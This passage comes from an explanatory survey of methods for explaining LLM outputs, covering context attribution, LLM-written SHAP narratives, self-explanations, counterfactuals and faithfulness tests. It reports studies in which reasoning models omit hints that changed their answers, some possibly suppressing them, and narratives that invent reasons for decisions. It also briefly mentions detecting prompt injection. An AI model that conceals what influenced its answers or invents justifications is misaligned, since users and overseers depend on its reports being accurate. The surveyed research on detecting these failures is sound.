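| Granite-3.3-8B, CNN/Daily Mail | Probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, CNN/Daily Mail | Similarity | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | Similarity | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/Daily Mail | Similarity | 14.1 | 13.5 |

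MExGen won every comparison, but the test favours it. MExGen calculates its scores by deleting units and measuring the change, which is also how the test evaluates them, while the models had to answer without trying any deletions. The larger model, DeepSeek-V3, came close on one dataset. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller for current ones.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses fewer runs by assuming that most sentences don't matter. It removes a random selection of sentences, on average half of them, and records the probability p of the original answer. After repeating this, it fits a linear formula to log(p/(1 − p)), using Lasso to push most weights to zero. Each sentence's weight is its score. In one example, 32 runs were enough to explain an answer about the weather in Antarctica, given a context of 98 sentences. Two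 sentences were mainly responsible, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula fitted well.

ContextCite can also explain one statement in a longer answer. It keeps the text before the statement fixed and measures only the statement's probability.

With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three other methods on two small models and three datasets. One of those methods, which adds up the model's attention to each sentence, did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

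Removing many sentences at once, chosen at random, helps when a text repeats itself. If either of two sentences is enough for the answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, because the other is still there. With random removals, each sentence makes a difference when the other is missing, so both get credit. However, the weights then describe how the model behaves when much of the context is missing, which may differ from how it behaves when the context is complete or nearly complete.

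ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused a model to make a statement, even if those sentences don't support it. If the model misread a sentence, ContextCite should point to that sentence, whereas a search for supporting evidence would find nothing. This also makes it useful against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, ContextCite gave the hidden instructions the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time.

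### Facts that the model already knows

A sentence can support an answer and still score near zero if the model learned the same fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage confirming that a command works in an old version of a programming library. The model may give the same answer without the passage.

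Trinh and colleagues compared the passage rankings that ContextCite and three other methods produced before and after fine-tuning added the relevant knowledge to a model. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the agreement for Llama-3-8B was between 0.36 and 0.43. They count this as a failure, because the passages support the answer as well as they did before. But if the fine-tuned model no longer needs a passage, a lower score is correct. A reader can't tell from a low score whether a passage is irrelevant or merely redundant, and may discard evidence needed to check the answer.

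Some scores may not reflect content. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change an LLM's output and that unnatural text can make it refuse to answer.

### Combinations of words

All these methods give each unit a separate score, which can be misleading when one word's effect depends on another. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model rates each version of this sentence +1 if it contains both "never" and "fails" or neither, and −1 if it contains only one. Leave-one-out gives each word +2, as if each were positive on its own. A linear formula fitted to all four versions gives each word 0. The effect comes from the two words together, like the joint effect of income and self-employment in the loan model.

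SPEX describes a model's output as a sum over groups of units:

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

Here m lists which units are present, k is a group of units, and F(k) is the strength of that group's joint effect. The sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's units are present. For the example above, F is 1 for the pair and 0 for every other group.

An input of 100 units contains about 75 million possible groups of five, too many for SPEX to test them all. It relies on nearly all of them having no effect. It chooses which units to remove using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over noisy channels, and decodes the model's responses to find the few groups that matter. This works for inputs of up to about 1,000 units, while earlier methods for finding interactions were limited to about 20.

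Kang and colleagues used SPEX to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. They then asked the model whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

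Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the cost about tenfold. They noticed that when a large group of words has a strong joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Ensembles of decision trees learn such patterns easily, so ProxySPEX trains one to predict the LLM's output from the units present, and reads the interactions from the trees. It reproduced the outputs 15 to 25 per cent more faithfully than a linear Lasso formula, the kind that ContextCite uses. The following table shows roughly how many runs each method needs:

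| Method | Runs | Finds interactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100 for 100 units | No |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in tests | No |
| MExGen with C-LIME | 500 to 1,000 for 100 units | No |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 units | Yes |
| SPEX | About 20,000 for 100 units | Yes |

SPEX can fail if many groups matter, and a long list of interactions is slow to read.

### How far the cost can fall

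Leave-one-out normally needs one run for every unit. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that, under one assumption, the number of runs needn't grow with the length of the prompt. Their method fades pieces of text partly out instead of deleting them, and uses the model's derivatives to estimate the effect of removing each one. The assumption, called stability, is that the higher-order terms in the model's response to this fading shrink quickly. To estimate every score with an error of about ε, the method then needs a number of runs proportional to

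√log(1/ε) / ε

so halving the error slightly more than doubles the runs. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. But each run costs more than an ordinary one, and the method needs the model's internals, so a customer of a closed model can't use it. Their experiments used a model with only about a billion parameters.

Longer outputs also take more computation to explain. Many LLMs write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a user may want to know which earlier steps led to each later one. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that the number of runs needed to test such attributions grows with the square of the chain's length, so doubling a long chain roughly quadruples the runs.

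### Descriptions of one model by another

An LLM can also take the place of a person who looks at evidence about a model and describes the model in words. Its description may read like a self-explanation, but it is an account of another system, based only on the evidence a program has given the LLM.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, used this approach to describe internal features of the Gemma-2 models. A common shortcut is to show an LLM the texts that activate an internal feature most strongly and ask what they have in common. Their system, InterpAgent, treats the answer as a hypothesis:

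1. The LLM writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right, and 12 similar texts that shouldn't.
2. A program runs them through the model and records the activations.
3. Seven measures score the hypothesis, including how well it separates the two sets of texts.
4. The LLM revises the hypothesis in light of its failures, and the cycle repeats.

The original label for one internal feature was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but testing showed that the feature responded mainly to informal French. For another feature, hypotheses about computer code and about medical research did equally well, so the system reported that no single label was adequate.

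A revised hypothesis ranked above the original for 64 per cent of internal features when the system used GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence that testing can help than the French example is, because the system made up to four revisions. If four revisions and the original were all equally good, one of the revisions would still rank first 80 per cent of the time.

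### Combining the reasons that judges give

LLMs often judge texts such as essays or job applications. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) presents a way to combine the reasons LLMs give for their judgments. An LLM compares many pairs of items, describing how the two differ and judging which is stronger in each respect. Another LLM call groups these remarks into a list of features, and a statistical model estimates each item's score on each feature.

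If Δ is the difference between two items' scores on feature k, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, the model assumes that

- the judge mentions feature k with probability σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γₖ)
- if the judge mentions it, the first item wins on it with probability σ(Δ + β)

The number γₖ accounts for how readily the judge mentions feature k, and β accounts for a preference for whichever item comes first. If γₖ is −2, for example, the judge would mention the feature 21 per cent of the time when the items are equal on it, and 50 per cent of the time when they differ by 2. So when the judge doesn't mention a feature, that is evidence that the items are similar in that respect.

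Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters with 16 relevant features planted. It recovered all 16 features, while LLMs given all the letters, or samples of them, missed some features and merged others.

They also use the reasons to audit an LLM's decisions. The audit gives each item an overall score and divides that score among the features to show what the LLM rewards. Each reason may be the judge's own account of a comparison, but the audit's conclusion comes from an outside statistical model that combines many reasons. The conclusion still depends on what the judge mentions. If an LLM favoured applicants with certain names but never gave names as a reason, names wouldn't be on the list of features.

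### Putting SHAP scores into prose

Few loan applicants can interpret a SHAP value of −10, so several systems use an LLM to turn SHAP values into a short letter. People tend to like the results. In a medical application, *NEURON* (2026) reports that such narratives scored 0.81 on criteria that reflect human needs, against 0.56 for the SHAP values alone. The narratives mentioned features that accounted for 94 per cent of the total SHAP importance. But *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes such narratives as a reason for trust, not an aid to decisions.

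They can also be wrong. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained models on data about credit, employment, school results and law school, and selected 100 unfavourable decisions from each. Five LLMs received each person's details and the three largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation. Another LLM extracted the claims, and a program compared them with the originals:

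| LLM | Correct values | Correct direction of effect | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86 per cent of the direction errors, the LLM presented a feature that favoured the person as a reason for the decision against them. GPT-4o mini did this with one to five years of work experience in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience shows commitment. More women than men had that amount of experience, so the letters gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men. Changing the age stated in the prompt barely affected a similar gap between younger and older employees, which suggests that the feature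 values caused the gap.

Some LLMs invented reasons. In a third of the school cases, all three SHAP values favoured the student, so the values didn't explain the decision, and an honest letter would have had to say so. Two of the LLMs instead told some students with no failed classes that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini also told some students that their poor health could affect their results, although the prompt stated that the model had not used health.

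Omissions were rarer among the top three features, which even the weakest LLM mentioned at least 91 per cent of the time. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38 per cent of non-white law school applicants and 12 per cent of white ones that race had played no role, which used up part of each letter's 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15 per cent of the less important features when the prompt included race and 28 per cent when it didn't.

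Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting what the LLM may write and checking the result. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that compares the values, directions and order in a narrative with the SHAP table, and returns corrections to the LLM that wrote it. This should catch most of the errors in the table above, but it doesn't test the reasons a narrative adds. For the refused loan applicant, an LLM could write that not being self-employed counted slightly against them because employees have less control over their earnings. The value, direction and rank would all be correct, but the SHAP scores provide no evidence for the claim about control over earnings.

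## Asking a model to explain one of its answers

An LLM that explains its own answer usually has only the conversation to work from, whereas one that turns SHAP values into a letter has those values. If a lender asks why an LLM wrote "refused" after reading a loan applicant's file, the model runs again on the file, its answer, the new question and any working it wrote. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) describes this as "simply another execution of the language model". Unlike a LIME or SHAP score, a self-explanation isn't calculated from how the model responds to altered inputs.

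The lender could even ask the model to explain an answer the model never wrote. If the lender pasted in "approved" and asked for the reasons, the model could easily give some, since the file also contains points in the applicant's favour.

Self-explanations may still be true. If debt made the model more likely to write "refused", it may also make the model more likely to mention debt when asked why. But the only way to find out is to test the explanation, and some kinds of explanation are much easier to test than others.

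### Explaining before or after the answer

If the lender asks why only after the model has answered, the question can't affect the answer. But many prompts ask for an answer and an explanation together, such as "Approve or refuse, and give your reasons". The request for reasons is then part of the input that produces the answer, even if the answer comes first. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking for an explanation can make answers less accurate, as can adding "Please answer this question". The model may therefore be explaining an answer it would not have given if asked only for a decision.

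An explanation can influence the answer more directly if the model writes it first. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) studied explanations written before and after the answer, and noted that previous work had found mixed effects on accuracy. Training older models to write explanations made them slightly less accurate in either order, while step-by-step reasoning often helps newer models, especially with mathematics.

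### Five forms of self-explanation

Suppose the applicant's file says that she earns £90,000, owes £30,000 on credit cards and works for an insurance company. The lender could ask for an explanation in any of these forms:

| Form | Example | Check by rerunning the model |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted words | "owes £30,000 on credit cards" | Delete the words and see whether the decision changes |
| Importance scores | Debt 0.7, job 0.2, income 0.1 | Remove features in order of importance, over several runs |
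| Free prose | "Despite a good salary, her debts make repayment uncertain." | No direct check, because it doesn't specify a change to try |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Her salary is high. Her debts are a third of it. That is too risky, so refuse." | Change a step and let the model continue |
| Counterfactual | "I would have approved the loan if she had no debts." | Make the change and run the model once |

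### Quoted words

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares the words that models quote with the words that people choose. Brandl and Eberle later extended the study to newer models, and the current version covers four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews, news articles about forced labour and claims about climate change, and quoted the words that supported their answers.

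The models' agreement with people depended on the task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film reviews, which are short and full of obvious clues such as "terrible". It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 for the news articles and from 0.12 to 0.24 for the climate claims. But the annotators' agreement with each other on the climate claims was only 0.36, so the models' low scores there partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

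Agreement with people measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the quoted words in the reviews and articles, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell relative to the alternative. Masking the models' quotations had at least as much effect as masking the words that people had chosen, especially over the first tenth of the text. However, this was after a search had put the most influential words first. When the quoted words were masked in random order, the probability didn't fall so sharply. The quotations therefore included words that influenced the answer, but didn't show which had the most influence.

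The quotations also did better than layer-wise relevance propagation, which gave high scores to formatting such as the marker that opens the text. But this comparison favoured the quotations because the attribution method had to rely on its own ranking. The study tested faithfulness only on correct answers, although users may most want an explanation when a model is wrong.

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, some objective and some subjective. The words the models quoted to explain their answers largely matched human judgment, but did not fully and accurately reflect the models' decision processes. Randl and colleagues see these quotations as the models' guesses at an explanation, based on their training data.

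The two studies are compatible, because a quotation can include some influential words and omit others. Suppose the loan model quoted only the words about credit-card debt. Deleting them might well lead to an approval, and the quotation would then pass the test even though it omitted the applicant's job, which also counted against her.

A failed deletion test is harder to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that LLMs may keep predicting a sentiment even after every word that expresses it is deleted. This may mean that the quoted words never mattered, or that the model answers differently when the text no longer contains enough information.

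### Importance scores

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models to decide whether two database records described the same thing and to score how much each feature contributed to the decision. For records of a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 camera, for example, a model might give "D850" a score of 0.8, "D750" 0.6 and "Full-frame" 0.1. The prompts defined the scores but left the models to decide how to calculate them.

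Across ten datasets, the ranking of features depended considerably on how the researchers asked. They used a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request with ten worked examples. The average rank correlations between the resulting explanations were:

| Model | Plain and step-by-step | Plain and worked examples | Step-by-step and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
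| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Some of this variation could arise because a different prompt changes how a model decides. It is harder to excuse the mismatch between a model's scores for whole fields, such as a product's name, and its scores for the individual words in them. When Teofili and colleagues ranked the fields by their average word score, the result correlated only weakly with the model's own ranking of the fields. The correlations were mostly below 0.2 and never above 0.38.

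The researchers also ran a deletion test like the one for MExGen. They removed from a tenth to nine-tenths of the features in order of importance and measured how well the model could still match records. Post-hoc methods designed for this task did significantly better than the models' own scores, but needed many more runs.

Teofili and colleagues' solution, Ellmer, uses self-explanations to narrow down the features that a post-hoc method tests. It collects the features that a model ranks highest under the three prompts and keeps the ones that appear most often. The results were about as good as those of a full post-hoc search, with as little as a tenth of the computation. A self-explanation can therefore be useful even if it is only partly right, as long as another method tests it.

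### LAMP

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, use a model's importance scores without assuming that they are true. They ask what happens to the model's answer if someone changes the scores. Their analogy is a home buyer with 50 clones, each with slightly different priorities. If we ask all the clones how likely they are to make an offer on the same house, we can work out how the buyer's decision depends on each priority. For an LLM, the method works as follows:

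1. Ask the model for the probability of its answer, the factors behind it and a weight for each factor. Repeat the request, and have the model condense the lists into five factors.
2. Change each weight by a small random percentage. Give the model the same text and factors with the new weights, and ask for the probability again.
3. After many repetitions, fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from the weights.

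LIME fits the same kind of formula to the presence or absence of words, while LAMP fits it to the model's stated reasons, which people often find easier to interpret. In the loan case, a large coefficient for debt would mean that the model becomes more confident about refusing the loan when the prompt puts more weight on debt.

The changes have to be small enough for a linear formula to fit, but large enough to stand out from the randomness in the model's answers. Chen and colleagues estimate the formula's mean squared error as

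‖H‖²δ⁴/36 + σ²/(nδᵈ)

where δ is the largest change allowed, H measures how curved the relationship is, σ² is the random variation, n is the number of repetitions and d is the number of factors. The first term grows with δ and the second shrinks, so the error is smallest at

δ* = (9dσ² / n‖H‖²)^(1/(4+d))

LAMP discards any repetitions with larger changes than this.

Chen and colleagues tried LAMP on film reviews, harmful-looking prompts, hateful text and clinical case studies. LAMP's formulas explained about as much of the variation in the models' answers as LIME's did. LAMP's coefficients agreed overall, but not completely, with human judgments, including those of three gastroenterologists on the clinical cases.

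LAMP shows which stated factors a model responds to, but Chen and colleagues don't claim that it reveals how the model reached its original answer. The new weights are in the prompt, so the model may just be following them. For example, it could become more confident about refusing when the weight on debt rises, even if debt played no part in the first decision.

### Free prose and step-by-step reasoning

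Most users see explanations written in free prose, the hardest form to check. A reader can't tell from "Despite a good salary, her debts make repayment uncertain" whether the model would have approved the loan if she had owed £20,000, or nothing. A person or another model has to turn the explanation into a prediction before anyone can test it. Asking the model again would only produce another explanation, which could agree with the first even if both were wrong.

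Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's written self-explanations convincing even when its answer was wrong. They attribute this partly to LLMs being trained to produce coherent, helpful text, and partly to the models' tendency to agree with users.

A model writes step-by-step reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning can be part of the cause of that answer. If the reasoning says that the debts are too large, the model has those words in its context when it chooses between "approved" and "refused", and changing them may change the decision. But parts of the file that the reasoning never mentions can also influence the model. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) test whether explanations of both kinds are sufficient to account for the answer, and conclude that they are not.

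### Self-generated counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a claim about the model's behaviour that can be tested. If the model's explanation is that it would have approved the loan without the debts, the lender can delete the debts from the file and run the model again. Researchers call the counterfactual valid if the model then gives the predicted answer.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, carried out this test with seven open models on six datasets. The model answered a question, rewrote it so that its answer would change to a specified target, and then answered the rewritten version. Sometimes it did so in a fresh conversation, and sometimes with its first answer and the request for a rewrite still in view. The following table shows the percentage of valid counterfactuals for two of the larger models:

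| Task | Llama 3.3 70B: fresh | Llama 3.3 70B: in view | Mistral Small 24B: fresh | Mistral Small 24B: in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people, such as loans | 90 | 77 | 84 | 90 |
| Whether income exceeds $50,000 | 67 | 99 | 53 | 99 |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88 | 71 | 82 | 100 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94 | 86 | 98 | 99 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 87 | 69 | 84 | 98 |
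| School mathematics problems | 13 | 61 | 0 | 86 |

Mathematics was the hardest task, partly because the model had to produce a particular number rather than just a different label. In one example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered that a parcel weighed 16 pounds. When asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it increased the initial weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model's own answer was 26.

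Mistral Small's score on these problems rose from 0 to 86 per cent when it could see the earlier conversation, probably because the conversation contained the target number and the model could repeat it without solving the problem. The lender therefore needs to start a new conversation to find out how a model would treat a new case.

Larger models generally produce more valid counterfactuals. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results for fresh conversations, the larger model did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons between two models from the same family. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer trend across ten models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, tested on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the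 share of counterfactuals that changed the model's answer. Larger models also made more of their edits to words that people had marked as relevant.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried having the model first identify the main evidence for its answer and then change only that evidence. The resulting counterfactuals made smaller edits and matched the human markings better, but they were less faithful because they changed the model's answer less often. In a study by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, a similar prompt reduced the validity of Llama 3.3's counterfactuals from 90 to 47 per cent on decisions about people but raised it slightly on some other tasks.

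### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

A valid counterfactual can still be useless. "I would have approved the loan if she had no debts and earned a million pounds" is probably true of almost any lender, and it doesn't show how much debt she could have had and still been approved. A more useful explanation describes the smallest change that alters the decision.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how close models come to this by using tasks with so few possible inputs that they could run the model on all of them. One task was to predict from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920 possible inputs. The other tasks were to predict house prices and heart disease.

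Because the researchers knew the model's answer in every case, they could find the true minimal counterfactual and calculate

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x is the original case, x′ is the model's counterfactual and x* is the nearest case with the other answer. The distance d runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the greatest distance between any two cases.

When seven models received a simple request for a counterfactual, nearly all their suggestions were valid, but the changes were much larger than necessary. Every suggestion from OpenAI's o3 was valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9 per cent of the counterfactuals were minimal.

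When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models often suggested changes that were too small. Average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 per cent, meaning that most suggestions didn't change the answer. The valid suggestions were very close to the minimum, with an average excess distance of 0.02 or less for o3. No model found the exact minimum more than 32 per cent of the time on any task.

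The second kind of failure could do more harm. A doctor might hear that a model would have rated a patient's risk of heart disease as low if his blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. If the model would still have rated the risk as high, the doctor now believes something false about the model and may give the patient bad advice.

Kalyvas and colleagues found that counterfactuals stayed close to the original text, but they measured the size of the edit, not how far it went past the point where the model's answer changes. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" changes one word of a film review but may go far past that point.

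Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures:

- **Unstable answers.** They tested Llama 3.3 with 50 versions of the income prompt. Of the suggestions that had failed originally, 91 per cent failed under every version, so random variation was not to blame.
- **Trouble measuring distance.** The reasoning models could pick the closest of four cases at least 98 per cent of the time, so this couldn't explain their failures. The other models managed only 58 to 72 per cent, so it may have contributed to theirs.
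- **Not predicting their own answers.** In 30 samples of reasoning from a DeepSeek-R1 model, it compared distances correctly but never explicitly asked what it would answer itself. It often referred to the decision boundary of some other model that it couldn't examine.

They then told the DeepSeek model to predict its own answer to each candidate before choosing one. Validity on the house-price task rose only from 21 to 23 per cent, and its predictions were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

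These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still make mistakes. In Teofili and colleagues' experiments with database records, 17 to 21 per cent of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's counterfactuals for whole fields did not change its answer, depending on the prompt.

### Generating several counterfactuals and checking them

Checking a counterfactual takes only one run, so a user can generate several and discard the failures. Randl and colleagues have the model write candidates with high randomness, then rerun it on each and keep the valid ones. They also provide a formula for estimating how many attempts are needed. If each attempt had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one valid counterfactual 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). In their experiments, this method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations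 in Large Language Models* (2024) had also concluded that counterfactuals can be highly faithful but that users need to check each one.

This procedure guarantees that the change is valid, but not that it is minimal. The lender could keep the valid candidate closest to the original file, but a smaller change might still work. A successful check also confirms only the change the lender tried. If the model approves the loan once the debts are gone, the lender still doesn't know whether the model would have approved a self-employed applicant with the same debts.

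## Testing whether a self-explanation is faithful

Rerunning a model on one changed input can confirm or refute one claim about the model. Judging a whole explanation is harder because there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. If the lender's LLM refuses an applicant and gives her debts as the reason, there is no record of the real reason to check this against. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't establish the real reason by judging the explanation either.

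Researchers test what should follow if the explanation is true. If a model refused an applicant because of debt, the reason given in its explanation, changing the debts should affect the decision more than changing something the explanation leaves out. Reading the explanation should also help people predict how the model will treat similar applicants.

These tests check whether an explanation describes what drove the answer. When a model reasons before it answers, researchers can also test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this by cutting the reasoning short, adding a mistake to it, rewording it or replacing it with dots, and then letting the model answer. If the answer stays the same despite a mistake, the model may not have used its written reasoning. But Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency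 of Natural Language Explanations*, object that the model may not have needed any reasoning to answer the question.

### Inserted words

Atanasova and colleagues introduced a simple test in 2023:

1. Run the model on an input and record its answer.
2. Insert a word into the input, run the model again and ask for an explanation.
3. If the answer has changed, check whether the explanation mentions the new word. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.

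*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the open model Qwen2.5-72B. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither. In one example, the text described a teacher warning her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the statement was that she was trying to have her class enjoy the trip. The model answered "neither". When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", it switched to "contradicts", with a probability of 97 per cent, and its explanation mentioned the new word.

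In the other example, a man was sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the statement was that an older man was outdoors. The model was almost certain that the answer was "neither". Adding "greyish" before "building" changed its answer to "follows", with a probability of 94 per cent. The model explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and didn't mention "greyish".

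A model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole input in every explanation, even though such explanations are uninformative. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) proposed the correlational counterfactual test, which avoids this problem. It measures whether explanations mention words with large effects on the model's prediction more often than words with small effects.

### Phi-CCT

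Siegel and colleagues simplified the correlational test into one called Phi-CCT, which records only whether each inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose a researcher inserts a word into each of 100 inputs, with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 30 | 20 |
| Didn't change the answer | 10 | 40 |

Phi-CCT is the correlation between the two yes-or-no facts:

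φ = (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.41

The numbers under the square root are the two row totals and the two column totals. A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned every word that mattered and no others, while 0 would mean that whether they mentioned a word was unrelated to whether it mattered.

The original test considers only the top row, as *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) explains. It would give this model 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent. If the model copied out every input, its score would rise to 100 per cent. Phi-CCT would give it no credit, because its explanations would mention the words that didn't matter just as often as the words that did. The paper also uses Phi-CCT to train models.

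Phi-CCT needs only the text of the model's answers, so it also works for models whose owners don't reveal probabilities. In Siegel and colleagues' experiments, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the more detailed correlational test, compared with 9 per cent for the original test.

The score depends heavily on how often an inserted word changes the answer. Suppose the researcher tries 5,000 insertions, of which only 50 change the answer. If the explanations still mention 60 per cent of the words that change the answer and 20 per cent of those that don't, Phi-CCT falls from 0.41 to 0.10, because there are now 990 needless mentions and only 30 useful ones. Such imbalances are common. On one dataset, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. The measure therefore favours short explanations, which contain fewer needless mentions.

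To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues asked for explanations of five different lengths. For each length, they plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, then calculated the area under the curve. This measure, F-AUROC, ranges from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones. If the researcher in the example used only one length, F-AUROC would be 0.70 whether influential words were common or rare.

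Siegel and colleagues applied these tests to 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. Larger models had more faithful explanations than smaller ones in the same family, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on the tasks. But these were common-sense tasks, in which the most plausible reason is often the real one. They warn that the trend may not hold when a model has an incentive to conceal its real reasons.

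The tests are also crude. *The Probabilities Also Matter* acknowledges that they can miss synonyms and would accept an illogical explanation if it mentioned the right words. An inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by making the model attend more to something else in the input.

### Hidden hints

A hint test replaces the random word with a cue that should be irrelevant. The lender could add a note to the applicant's file saying that the branch manager expects an approval. If the LLM then approves the loan instead of refusing it, a faithful explanation would mention the note.

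Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023. They added biasing features to questions, such as a suggested answer, and found that the models' step-by-step reasoning didn't mention these features even when they had affected the answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it.

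*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was 54 per cent, for example, when the hint was an answer suggested by the user.

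A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress any mention of it. The final answers may instead omit the hint because they are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not find out about the hint.

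The exact percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

Hint tests also share a weakness with the original inserted-word test. They count only cases where the hint changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every hint, influential or not, would score 100 per cent. They also become less useful as models improve, which Mayne and colleagues call the "vanishing signal problem" in their 2026 study of whether explanations help an observer. If hints no longer change a model's answers, there is no influence for the model to report. In the system card, the safety report published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated test of whether its models' reasoning was faithful.

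### Changing whole concepts

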